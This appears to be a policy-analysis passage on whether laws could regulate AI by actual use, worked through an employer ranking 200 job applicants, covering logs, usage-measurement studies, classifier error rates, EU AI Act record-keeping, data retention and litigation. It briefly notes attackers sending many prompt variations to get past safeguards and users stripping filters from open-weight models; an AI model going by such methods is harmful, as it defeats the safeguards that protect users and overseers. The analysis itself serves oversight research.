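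Timing is the most serious problem. If the agent takes three seconds over each application, it scores all 200 in ten minutes. New York City's hiring law requires employers to notify candidates in advance, but at that point the manager did not yet know that the agent would score anyone. The EU's requirements for data checks and a conformity assessment must also be met before use. If these duties begin only with the first score, they start too late for the people the agent is already scoring.

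Nannini and colleagues outline a way to act earlier. Software would match each action an agent proposes to a type of decision, such as rejecting an applicant. It would then combine the risks recorded for that type with live data, such as the model's confidence and the characteristics of the people affected, to decide how much human oversight the action needs. The same type of decision could therefore need more oversight on some occasions than on others. The office agent might have to stop before sending invitations or archiving applications. The scheme works best when an action has only one likely meaning. The same command archives an old newsletter or a job application, so the software would have to work out what the message is and why the agent is archiving it.

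## What data would a use-based test need, and how accurate could it be?

A legal test based on realized function would need more than a system's activity log. For example, an office agent's log of 150 archived messages is not evidence that 150 people lost their chance at a job. The other records needed depend on the law's criteria. In hiring, laws like New York City's and Colorado's apply roughly when an organisation used a system to assess real applicants and let the result influence who got the job.

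### Seven facts about one vacancy

Answering that question requires seven facts. The table shows which of these a provider's telemetry (the records a system produces in operation) would normally contain, if the provider keeps it, and which only the employer has.

| Fact | Why it matters | Provider's logs | Employer's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who used the system | A recruiter scoring a CV is treated differently from the applicant improving it | The account and often the company, but rarely the person's job | Name and job |
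| Whether the user was assessing a person | Practice files and invented applicants don't count | The text of the CVs, but not whether the vacancy was real | The vacancy and the applications |
| What the system produced | A ranking evaluates people, while a list of phone numbers does not | Yes | Yes, if staff save it |
| Which tools acted | An agent can reject people as well as score them | The agent's calls, but not always their results | The mailbox, calendar and other accounts |
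| Whether a person reviewed the output | Real human involvement takes a system outside California's privacy rules | Only approvals inside the product | Only if the employer records it |
| Whether the decision followed the output | Influence on the decision is the trigger in New York City and Colorado | No | The lists of interviews and hires |
| How often this happened | A standing practice differs from one attempt | Across all customers of this product | Across all products the employer uses |

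Even with both sets of records, it can be hard to tell whether a decision followed the output. Suppose the assistant ranks 200 applicants and 18 of the 20 people the employer interviews were in its top 20. Choosing at random would have given about two (20 × 20 / 200), but a careful recruiter who never saw the ranking might have picked many of the same people. The employer's recruitment software could help if it shows which files staff opened. If they opened only 20 before sending the invitations, they almost certainly relied on the ranking alone. If they opened all 200, they may have read them or just clicked through.

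Some suppliers now give business customers more of these records. Anthropic's *Trace agents with OpenTelemetry on the Claude Platform* (2026) announces traces of agent activity in OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. A customer could use them to reconstruct which tools an agent called. Anthropic's *Smart reports, surveys, and pooled group budgets for Claude Enterprise* (2026) describes reports that show a company what work its staff do with Claude and where. An employer could learn from these reports that its recruiters use Claude to rank applicants when the rules forbid it, but neither product can show whether anyone read the applications.

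### Measuring conversations

The companies that run chat assistants already study how people use them. Their studies count conversations, messages or tool calls, while the laws apply to decisions about people. An employer may paste 200 CVs into one conversation or open a new conversation for each CV, so one vacancy can count once or 200 times.

Anthropic's main method is Clio (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024). A model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wants done. Software groups similar answers into clusters. A model then writes a title and summary for each cluster and arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad categories down to thousands of narrow ones. Analysts see the summaries and counts but not the conversations. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so the method is cheap enough to use widely.

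Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. Clio assigned 94% to the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is good evidence that Clio can measure large categories of use, such as web and mobile app development, which it found made up over 10% of one million real conversations. The test is much weaker evidence that Clio can measure a use as rare as ranking job applicants, which would be a small part of a broad category such as business writing.

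To protect privacy, Clio also discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, which hides rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how attackers might extract private information from Clio, gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 chats. Tamkin and colleagues also left out business customers, who are the most likely to rank applicants. They add that Clio can't establish a user's intentions or what happens outside the conversation, or prove that a use is absent.

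Anthropic's safety staff use a version without these privacy limits. It has no minimum cluster size, and authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts, including some that use Anthropic's API. The company used it to find and ban a network of accounts that generated spam for search engines. So a provider can search for a forbidden use, at least among customers whose data it keeps.

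In the same work, Tamkin and colleagues found a problem for any search for conversations where AI is used in hiring. They had a model rate how concerning a sample of conversations was, and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. The two agreed fairly well across clusters, with a correlation of 0.71, but the classifiers often wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV or job application, perhaps because these documents contain so much personal information. A classifier looking for employers who rank applicants would have to tell them apart from a much larger group of applicants who paste in very similar text.

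### What happens when the question is badly worded

Anthropic (2026) let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and METR, run their own studies with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. Each group wrote questions for Claude to answer about roughly 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results. Because nobody could read the conversations, badly worded questions were hard to detect, so the groups tested theirs on WildChat, a public collection of chats. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude traffic, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

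Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains one cause of error. If a question requires a judgement about every conversation, Claude will make one even when the conversation gives no basis for it. "Which person is the user assessing?" would be a bad question for identifying hiring conversations, since Claude might count a book review as an assessment of the author. The appendix recommends an explicit "n/a" option, or a separate classifier that selects the relevant conversations first. It also warns that cluster descriptions can overstate harm, partly because the instructions favour descriptions that clearly name harmful behaviour. Anthropic withheld one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected that faulty wording had produced misleading results.

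Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies, after testers linked one cluster to a popular open-source tool. The change is sensible for privacy, but it will make uncommon uses even harder to see.

The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. That is far more than earlier research had suggested, and it supports the case for looking at use. But the figure can't be converted into a share of high-risk uses, because some of these tasks, such as emailing a client, affect other people but aren't on any legislator's list of high-risk uses.

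### The Economic Index and OpenAI's study

The Anthropic Economic Index is a series of reports on how people use Claude for work. For the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) asked Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts to measure features such as task complexity and purpose of use. The latest edition, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), added two things that a use-based test would need.

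A use-based test would benefit from continuous sampling. Earlier editions each relied on a single week, whereas the new one samples conversations every day. On 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, requests about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Hiring is also seasonal, so a regulator that sampled one quiet week could badly underestimate how much a system is used for it.

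The other is a classifier that sorts what Claude produces into more than 30 types. It found an identifiable output in 93% of chat and office-agent conversations, most often an explanation (17%), a document or report (15%) or guidance (11%). Anthropic notes that the type of output does not reveal its purpose. A ranking of applicants and a ranking of suppliers could each be a report, an analysis or a spreadsheet. A separate question sorts conversations into work, personal use and coursework, but both rankings would count as work.

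The June edition also linked usage records to a survey, with about 9,700 respondents after exclusions. Such a survey could in principle ask recruiters whether they followed the ranking, which no log records. But the sample was far from representative. Women made up only 12% of it and people in computing and mathematical jobs about 30%. Recruiters who break the terms of service also have a reason not to answer.

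OpenAI published a comparable study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025 with the Harvard economist David Deming. Language models sorted the messages by topic, by whether they concerned work and by what the user wanted, and nobody at OpenAI read them. About 70% of use was unrelated to work. The researchers checked their classifiers on WildChat, the collection that later misled some of Anthropic's partners. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, however, so they may resemble ChatGPT's users more closely than Anthropic's.

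Forklightning, a newsletter by one of the study's authors, explains that the study's user-intent classifier separates people who want advice from people who want a task done. About 49% of messages fell into the advice category, "Asking". The distinction is useful for economists, but it doesn't identify which messages could affect hiring. "Rank these 200 applicants" is a task and "Would you interview this person?" is a request for advice, but either can determine who gets a job. The study also covers only consumer use, so it would include a recruiter's messages from a personal account but not those sent through the employer's business subscription.

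Outsiders can't check most of these figures. In Guo's *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says that no independent source exists to corroborate what the companies publish. Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, which analyses real conversations on a public platform. Anthropic's pilot partly addresses this problem because the partners chose their own questions and could publish unwelcome findings, but Anthropic still ran the analysis and decided which results to share.

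### Measuring what agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build on Claude through its programming interface. The study used Claude to rate the risk of each call and whether a person was involved. It found signs of human involvement in 73% of calls, and only 0.8% looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls.

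Anthropic describes the figures for human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes wrongly identified a person as involved. This is right for involvement that appears in the text of the call, but the company can't see any review that happens later in the customer's own systems, which would make the true figure higher. These errors run in opposite directions, and nobody knows the size of either. The later review is the one that matters for the employer, because a manager who checks the shortlist does so after the agent has finished.

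Anthropic also could not reliably link separate calls into one session, so it might see the office agent's 200 opened files and 20 invitations without knowing that they belong to the same vacancy. It could not always tell real actions from simulated ones, and it suspected that many of the riskiest calls came from security tests. Sampling by call gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, so an agent that opens CVs one at a time would look busier than one that reads them all from a single file.

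In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) estimated use without access to a company's logs. The study collected 177,436 published tools that follow the Model Context Protocol, the main open standard for connecting agents to other software, and classified them with a language model. It used download counts, available for about a fifth of the servers that host these tools, as a proxy for use. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

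To check the classification, 14 people with advanced degrees in machine learning each labelled 100 tools. They agreed with the model on whether a tool reads, reasons or acts for 81% of tools, and on the area of work it supports for 78%. Six experts labelled how general the tools are and agreed with the model 72% of the time. Agreement can be high by chance when most items belong to one category, so Stein also reports Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.7 for the type of action but only about 0.3 for the area of work and for generality. The low values matter because, if trained people disagree about what a tool is for, there is no firm standard for measuring the model's accuracy.

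A download also does not show that anyone used the tool, as Stein acknowledges, and the count misses connectors that are built into a chatbot. The rating of a tool's stakes is based on the occupation it typically supports, so a calendar tool gets the same rating whether an agent uses it to book a dentist appointment or the 20 interviews. About 45% of downloads were of general tools, such as those that control a web browser, whose descriptions reveal the least about how they are used. The method is better suited to early warnings about a whole sector than to classifying one system. Stein used it in a trial with the UK's financial authorities to track tools that let agents make payments.

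### Looking for 5,000 conversations among 10 million

Suppose the assistant's provider has 10 million conversations, and in 5,000 of them (0.05%) someone ranks job applicants. The provider builds a classifier that is good by ordinary standards, catching 90% of these conversations (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others (its false-positive rate).

If 5,000 of 10 million conversations are about hiring, a classifier that detects 90% of them will flag 4,500. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 9,995,000, that adds 49,975 flags, and about 8% of the 54,475 total are correct. A provider that reported the share of conversations flagged would put hiring at 0.54%, almost 11 times the true share of 0.05%.

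If the provider knows the two error rates, it can correct the figure. The flagged share is made up of real cases that the classifier caught and other conversations that it flagged by mistake, and solving for the real share gives:

real share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In this example, the corrected estimate is (0.54475% − 0.5%) / (90% − 0.5%) = 0.04475% / 89.5% = 0.05%, which matches the true rate. A classifier can still be used to measure how common a use is even when about 11 of every 12 of its flags are wrong.

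The correction works only if the provider knows the false-positive rate very precisely. Suppose the provider believes that the rate is 0.5% but the true rate is slightly different:

| True false-positive rate | Conversations flagged | Corrected share, assuming 0.5% | Estimated hiring conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45% | 49,478 | −0.006% | −584 |
| 0.50% | 54,475 | 0.05% | 5,000 |
| 0.55% | 59,473 | 0.106% | 10,584 |

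An error of 0.05 percentage points in the false-flag rate is enough to make the estimated hiring share negative or double it. Measuring the rate this precisely takes a very large test. If staff checked the classifier on 20,000 conversations unrelated to hiring, they would expect 100 false flags but could easily get 80 or 120 by chance. The measured rate could then be anywhere from 0.4% to 0.6%, a wider range than in the table. To estimate the hiring share to between 0.04% and 0.06%, they would need to check about 2.4 million such conversations.

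Checking the flags themselves takes much less reading, 1,000 conversations instead of 2.4 million, and the provider doesn't need to know the false-positive rate. If reviewers read 1,000 of the 54,475 flagged conversations, chosen at random, they would find about 83 real cases. Allowing for chance, that implies between 3,600 and 5,400 real cases among all the flags. Dividing by the sensitivity of 90%, to account for real cases that weren't flagged, gives a total of 4,000 to 6,000.

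This method still depends on the classifier's sensitivity, which is hard to measure for a rare use. The 500 cases it missed are among more than 9.9 million unflagged conversations, so a reviewer would have to read about 20,000 of those to find one. The provider could test the classifier on invented hiring conversations, but real recruiters may phrase their requests differently. If the true sensitivity were 60%, the same 4,500 confirmed cases would imply 7,500 in total. People would also have to read customers' conversations, which Clio's research version was designed to avoid.

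Real uses can be rarer still. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that, in a sample of 250,000 conversations from one week, about 0.01% of US conversations asked Claude whom or what to vote for and about 0.002% broke the company's election rules. If these are shares of the whole sample, the second is about five conversations. A count that low is consistent with a long-run rate of about 2 to 12 per 250,000. A false-positive rate of 0.01% would produce 25 wrong flags, five times the estimated number of violations. The estimate is good evidence that violations were rare among the people sampled, but it is too imprecise to distinguish a rate of 0.002% in one week from 0.004% in another.

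### From a flag to a case

An estimate of how common a use is can support some legal duties. A rule could require a provider to investigate once applicant ranking exceeds a certain share of use, or to take steps against misuse it knows about, as the Council of the EU proposed in 2022. The provider wouldn't need to know which individual conversations actually involve the use.

A fine or an order against one employer, by contrast, requires showing that this employer ranked these applicants. Each flag from the classifier has an 8% chance of being correct, so an authority that wrote to every flagged user would contact about 11 uninvolved users for every real case. A stricter setting would give the provider far better leads. If the classifier caught only half of the real cases but wrongly flagged just 0.01% of the rest, it would produce about 3,500 flags, of which 71% would be correct. It would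 also miss 2,500 cases, so one setting can't serve both purposes well.

Repeated flags on one account are weaker evidence than they appear, because the errors are usually not independent. If they were, a false-positive rate of 0.5% would give an innocent account with 100 conversations five or more flags only about once in 6,000 times. But a careers adviser who pastes in CVs all day would trigger the same mistake repeatedly. The accounts with the most flags would therefore include both the heaviest users of the assistant for hiring and the people whose lawful work most resembles it. Counting accounts instead of conversations also matters because 5,000 conversations could come from 5,000 employers or from 25 employers who each pasted in 200 CVs one at a time.

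Even a perfect classifier could not prove the case, because it has no access to the employer's files. An authority can use the provider's records to decide where to look, but it needs the employer's records to establish what happened.

### What the AI Act requires companies to record

The EU AI Act contains duties to record and monitor use, but they apply only to high-risk systems. Four articles divide the work between the provider and the deployer:

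| Article | Who | Duty | Gap in the hiring case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it records events automatically throughout its lifetime | No general requirement to record human review or the final decision |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Does not reach logs that only the employer has |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and report risks and serious incidents | No duty to record how much weight the ranking had |
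| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime | Depends largely on what deployers pass on |

According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, logs must allow a level of traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose of the system". Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, says the logs must help with finding situations in which the system may present a risk or has undergone a substantial modification, monitoring the system after sale under Article 72, and letting deployers monitor its operation under Article 26. The stated purpose therefore affects what the system records about its use.

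Engineers tend to read these aims as questions about the software. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* guide recommends logging each input the system processes, to help identify inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and detect drift, a gradual change in performance. For a ranking tool, such a log could show that scores for older applicants fell after an update, but not whether recruiters ignored the scores or followed them blindly.

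*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercised. The paper proposes a minimum record of the interaction between person and system. It is doubtful that a court would read Article 12 so broadly, since its text refers to the functioning of the system. Still, the facts in the proposed record are close to the ones a use-based test lacks.

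The Act does require such a record in one area, the remote identification of people by their faces or other bodily features. Under Article 12, the logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. A similar list for hiring tools might include the vacancy, the ranking, the person who reviewed it and the applicants invited. Even that would show only that someone approved the shortlist, not how carefully they reviewed it.

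Article 26 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the provider's instructions and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect data, from deployers or other sources, to judge whether the system still complies with the Act. The provider must also use what it learns in its risk assessment under Article 9. This could work well for a dedicated ranking tool. If several employers report that recruiters never look past the top 20, the provider has evidence of a foreseeable misuse and has to respond. But an employer has little reason to report that its own recruiters read the rankings carelessly.

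The law firm Taylor Wessing lists keeping logs for at least six months among a provider's main duties, but six months is short for this purpose. An applicant rejected in January may not suspect a pattern until a former colleague mentions the software in September. By then, both companies could have deleted their logs. Under California's four-year rule, the employer would still have its records.

All four articles apply only to systems already classified as high-risk, which is the classification a use-based test would have to establish. A provider that consistently excludes hiring from the uses of its general assistant has no duty under them to keep records that might show employers using it for hiring. If an employer's use turns out to make the assistant high-risk, the employer takes on the logging duties for a system whose logs it did not design and may be unable to change. If the use counts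 only as misuse, the employer can immediately delete the chat with its 200 ranked applicants without breaching any of these articles.

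## Who could collect that data?

An employer can use the same model through a chat app, a recruitment product, a cloud company or a file it downloads and runs on its own machines. That choice determines who else, if anyone, has a record of the 200 applications.

### Five routes to a model

A provider sees the most when people use its own app. It has the CVs, the ranking and the account, and it usually knows which company is paying. But it may not keep this data for long. In Claude's business chat products, the customer's retention policy determines how long chats are kept, and a user can delete a chat sooner, according to Anthropic's *API and data retention*.

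Software companies instead use a developer interface (API), which lets their products send text to a model and receive its answer. If the employer uses a recruitment app that works this way, the provider's customer is the app maker, so the provider processes the CVs but may never learn which employer they came from. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that can include prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse (OpenAI's *Your data*). Anthropic by default keeps conversation content from its API only for its most capable models, also for 30 days. Many vacancies take longer than that to fill, so the provider may delete the log before the employer hires anyone.

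Cloud companies also resell models. Amazon processes the data for models on its Bedrock service and does not share it with their makers. For Claude Fable 5.2, AWS's *Data retention* states that Amazon will keep customers' prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, because Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when the first Fable model launched in June 2026, customers had to let Amazon send their data to Anthropic. Amazon now describes that setting as legacy. Google Cloud sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages, so the version a customer chooses determines which company holds the data.

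Amazon can also email customers to ask how they use its service, and may suspend those who don't answer (AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*). That resembles an investigator's power, but Amazon uses it to enforce contract terms and usage policies.

Under a zero-retention contract, the provider discards prompts and answers once it has responded. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and it may keep flagged chats for up to two years. In June 2026 it stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its strongest models, because some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests (Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*). An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping that one works.

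Banks and other regulated companies found this hard to accept, and both developers have since designed compromises. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that keeps the content on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's under encryption keys that the customer controls. Automated checks look for patterns across requests, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system that sends alerts to the customer, whose own staff investigate them. These checks look for things like cyberattacks, work on biological weapons and stolen passwords, so they would probably not flag a ranking of job applicants. But the customer still gets a log, which a regulator could ask to see.

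| Route | What the provider sees | What a company in between sees | What the employer sees | Whom a regulator could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's own app | Text and account, until deletion | No such company | Its staff's chats | Provider or employer |
| App built on a developer interface | Text, sometimes for 30 days, but often not the employer's name | App maker: text, account, perhaps the invitations | What the app shows and saves | App maker or employer |
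| Cloud resale, as on Bedrock | Nothing | Cloud company: text, for up to 30 days with some models | Its own records | Cloud company or employer |
| Zero-retention contract | Safety alerts, and sometimes flagged chats | Depends on the contract | Whatever it keeps | Mainly the employer |
| Open-weight model on the employer's machines | Nothing | No such company | Whatever it keeps | Employer |

Only the employer could hold records on all five routes. A regulator sees no data on any of them until it asks. If a law required providers to search for forbidden uses, customers could avoid the search by switching to a route lower in the table.

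### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model has publicly available trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, warns that once a model's weights are released, its developer cannot monitor deployments or trace misuse to its source. It adds that even companies selling access through an interface have a limited view of what customers do with their models.

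Download counts are a poor substitute. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had more than 3 million downloads a month from one hosting site. A single download could be used for one vacancy or by a recruitment agency with thousands. Users can also remove any filters that come with the model, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

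Developers of open models often have no ban on using them for hiring either. Widely used open models tend to have permissive licences, which leave little legal room to restrict later uses, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026). Some developers add a separate acceptable use policy.

Open-weight models are an easier case for the EU AI Act than the chat assistant. An employer that builds its own ranking tool on a downloaded model is clearly the provider of a high-risk system, but only the employer knows the tool exists.

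Researchers are working on ways to trace models. In an update on technical safeguards, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermark patterns inside a model's weights and methods for inferring whether one model derives from another. An inspector could use these to identify the model running on an employer's server, but would have to find the server first. Casper and colleagues also discuss staged release, in which a developer offers limited access to a model and watches for unexpected uses before publishing the weights. The developer might see recruiters using the model at that stage, but would learn nothing about later users.

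Tse and colleagues list local use of sensitive data as a benefit of open weights. The hiring case supports this, because an employer that ranks applicants with a model on its own machine exposes their CVs to fewer companies than one that pastes the CVs into a chat app.

### Legal limits on looking

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the employer is normally the "controller" of the applicants' data, meaning that it decides why and how to use them. A company that supplies an assistant to businesses is normally a "processor", which acts on the controller's instructions. If that company searched its customers' chats to find out who was hiring, it would be doing so for its own purpose, so it would become a controller for the search and need its own legal basis.

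The GDPR also requires companies to collect data for specified purposes, not to reuse them for incompatible ones, and to limit how much they keep, and for how long, to what those purposes require. A provider that keeps logs for 30 days to detect hacking can't assume it may search them for evidence of recruitment. Legislators could remove much of this obstacle by requiring the analysis, because the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal duty. They would still have to specify how much data the duty justified.

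Job applications are especially difficult to collect. The GDPR generally prohibits processing personal data that reveal someone's health, ethnic origin, religion or trade union membership, with exceptions such as explicit consent or a substantial public interest set out in law. A CV may mention a year of cancer treatment or a post in a union, and the Court of Justice of the EU held in 2022 that the prohibition also covers data that reveal such facts indirectly. Applicants gave their CVs to an employer and never agreed to an AI company's terms, so a provider that collected hiring chats would be gathering sensitive facts about people who may never have used its product.

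Health records raise the same problem, though the law does not always require their deletion. Anthropic offers US organisations that handle patients' data an arrangement under which it can retain the data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. The arrangement excludes consumer plans, where people without a doctor at hand are likely to ask about a cough.

Separately, the EU's ePrivacy Directive forbids anyone other than the users to listen to or store a communication without their consent, with some exceptions. Legislators wrote it with calls and messages between people in mind, and it probably does not cover a recruiter's chat with an assistant. It is less clear whether it covers an agent that reads the employer's mailbox, since that agent handles letters from 200 people.

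American courts have reached different results in wiretap cases with similar facts. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed a claim about an AI phone service that transcribed and analysed calls to dental clinics. The court treated the analysis as part of the service, and the supplier's use of call data to refine its AI as incidental (Covington's *Use of AI Call Center Without Consent Not a Federal Wiretap Violation* (2026)). California's statute is stricter. In August 2025 a court let a Domino's customer's suit proceed against ConverseNow, whose AI assistant takes telephone orders for restaurants, because the company could potentially use the calls to improve its own software. ConverseNow's contract with the restaurant did not protect it at that stage (National Law Review's *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025)). A year later another judge refused to dismiss similar claims against Otter.ai.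 *AI changes the conversation around California's wiretap law* (Dinzeo, 2026) describes that ruling as offering clues about the pending suits over ChatGPT and Grok.

These are early rulings, but the Californian ones suggest a risk for anyone monitoring use. A company that only answers a message looks like part of the conversation, but it looks more like an eavesdropper if it also studies the message for its own purposes. The risk is greatest for a provider behind someone else's app, because the person typing may not know the provider is there.

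Trade secrets are less of a barrier to regulators than companies sometimes suggest. Prompts can contain source code or plans for an unannounced product, and the EU's directive on trade secrets protects such information against unlawful disclosure. But the directive doesn't override laws that require companies to disclose information to authorities. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a company that cites trade secrets to refuse someone an explanation must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the two sides' interests. Trade secrets are a better reason to keep prompts out of a public database than to withhold them from an inspector.

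### Disputes over old chats

Once a company keeps conversations, other people ask for them. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in 2023, and in May 2025 a judge ordered the company to preserve its output logs. The order covered temporary chats and outputs from the developer interface, which OpenAI normally deleted after 30 days (Willison, *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats*). OpenAI argued that it already held tens of billions of conversations and that the order disregarded its users' privacy. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations (eWeek, *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*). In March 2026 the court added 88 million output logs (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

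In July 2026 the newspapers asked the court to sanction OpenAI, alleging that it had deleted billions of conversations or made them unsearchable (CADE Project, *New York Times-led group seeks sanctions against OpenAI in copyright case*). OpenAI called the allegations false and said it was defending its users' privacy (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge judge to sanction OpenAI in high-stakes AI copyright fight*).

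A second dispute followed a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, in which an 18-year-old killed eight people. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account in June 2025 but did not alert the police, and the shooter opened another account. Survivors and the provincial government are suing the company for negligence. On 3 December a federal judge in California ordered the release of the shooter's chats on 8 December, except those about weapons and explosives. *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the judge also found OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT. This US law restricts companies from disclosing users' electronic communications. If it doesn't protect chats, litigants will be able to get them more easily.

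Regulators may have to go to court too. As part of its own investigation, British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and in October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order (The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026)).

Users are also suing over who reads their chats. Two allege that outside contractors review millions of ChatGPT conversations without consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). In a privacy suit in August, OpenAI argued that the plaintiff had accepted terms saying it may disclose prompts to third parties (MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026)). A provider can therefore face a lawsuit for keeping chats, deleting them or letting people read them. A law requiring usage records would settle whether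 providers should keep or delete the records it covered, but it would also create a new archive for litigants to request.

### Work spread over several products

A provider sees only what passes through its own product. A recruiter might summarise CVs with one company's assistant, compare the summaries with another's and sort the results in a spreadsheet. Each company would see only part of the process, and that part would look like ordinary office work. A recruiter can also switch between a work account and a personal one. Closing an account doesn't stop a person from using the product, as the shooter's second account shows.

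Companies can look for links between accounts on their own service, and Anthropic gives this as one reason for keeping data for 30 days. They can't see activity on their competitors' services, and letting a regulator do so would mean pooling the conversations of several companies' customers. Most splitting of work across services is probably innocent, because people use whichever tool is open. The employer's hiring file would still show who was invited, however many products the recruiter used.

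### What other evidence would show

The AI Act already requires public authorities to register their use of high-risk systems in the EU database, but private employers don't have to. A declaration required of all employers would reveal which ones rank applicants with an AI assistant, if they answered honestly. New York City's hiring law lets employers stay silent when they consider themselves exempt, which has proved to be a weakness. Requiring every employer above a certain size to answer yes or no each year would help, because an authority can punish a false "no".

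**Incident reports.** Under the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents, including breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The assistant may be outside that class. Even if it were inside, someone would have to notice the incident, which is hard when it consists of 180 separate rejections.

**Inspections** would reveal the most. A data protection authority can demand the personal data an employer holds and enter its premises, however the AI system is classified. It could compare the ranking with the interview list and see which applications staff had opened, if the employer had kept those records. But inspectors can visit only a small fraction of employers, so they need a complaint or some other reason to inspect a particular one.

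Applicants can supply that reason. The GDPR entitles them to a copy of the data an employer holds about them, which should include a score if the employer saved it.

**Test purchases** are a good way to check the provider. EU product law lets market surveillance authorities obtain products under a cover identity. An official could buy a subscription, paste in 200 invented CVs and see whether the assistant ranks them despite the ban. This would show whether the ban has any technical effect, but not whether a real employer had ignored it.

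Testers can also send invented applications to employers, a method researchers have long used to study discrimination. If an employer interviews 17% of younger applicants and 3% of older ones, testers would need about 70 applications of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Sending that many is impractical for a single vacancy with 200 real applicants, but feasible across many vacancies. The test would show a difference in treatment, but not whether software or a person caused it.

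**Surveys** can measure how common the use is without anyone reading a chat. Recruiters may not admit to breaking their company's rules, so the survey can have each one privately toss a coin, answer "yes" if it lands heads, and answer truthfully if it lands tails. A "yes" then doesn't reveal whether a recruiter broke the rules. If 60% of 1,000 recruiters say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin and the remaining 10 come from the half who answered truthfully, so roughly 20% of recruiters have ranked applicants with an assistant. The coin toss widens the margin of error to about 6 points either way, compared with 2.5 for a direct question that everyone answered honestly. The survey would not identify the employer in the running example.

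**Vetted researchers** could collect some of this data under the EU's Digital Services Act, which lets them request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks. This could extend to ChatGPT now that the European Commission has designated it. Researchers might learn how often people ask ChatGPT to compare applicants, but they would not see the employer's decisions. They also could not use the Act to request data about a smaller company's assistant.

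### Is monitoring itself a harm?

The case against monitoring at this scale is strong. To find a few thousand hiring conversations, a provider has to process millions of others, including ones about debts, illnesses and marriages. Some users will stop asking legitimate questions if they know that software is checking each conversation against a list of regulated uses. As the New York Times case shows, a judge can also order a company to keep and disclose logs that its users thought were temporary. And the monitoring would copy the CVs of the applicants it is meant to protect into another archive.

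Defenders answer that nobody has to read the conversations. Anthropic's Clio method gives analysts grouped summaries, and OpenAI's new system reports only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic says that no employee can by default read the conversations it retains from its strongest models, that a few approved reviewers can see flagged ones, and that a tamper-proof log records each access. It is also unclear whether deleting everything protects the privacy of the 180 rejected applicants, who would then have no way to find out how the employer treated them.

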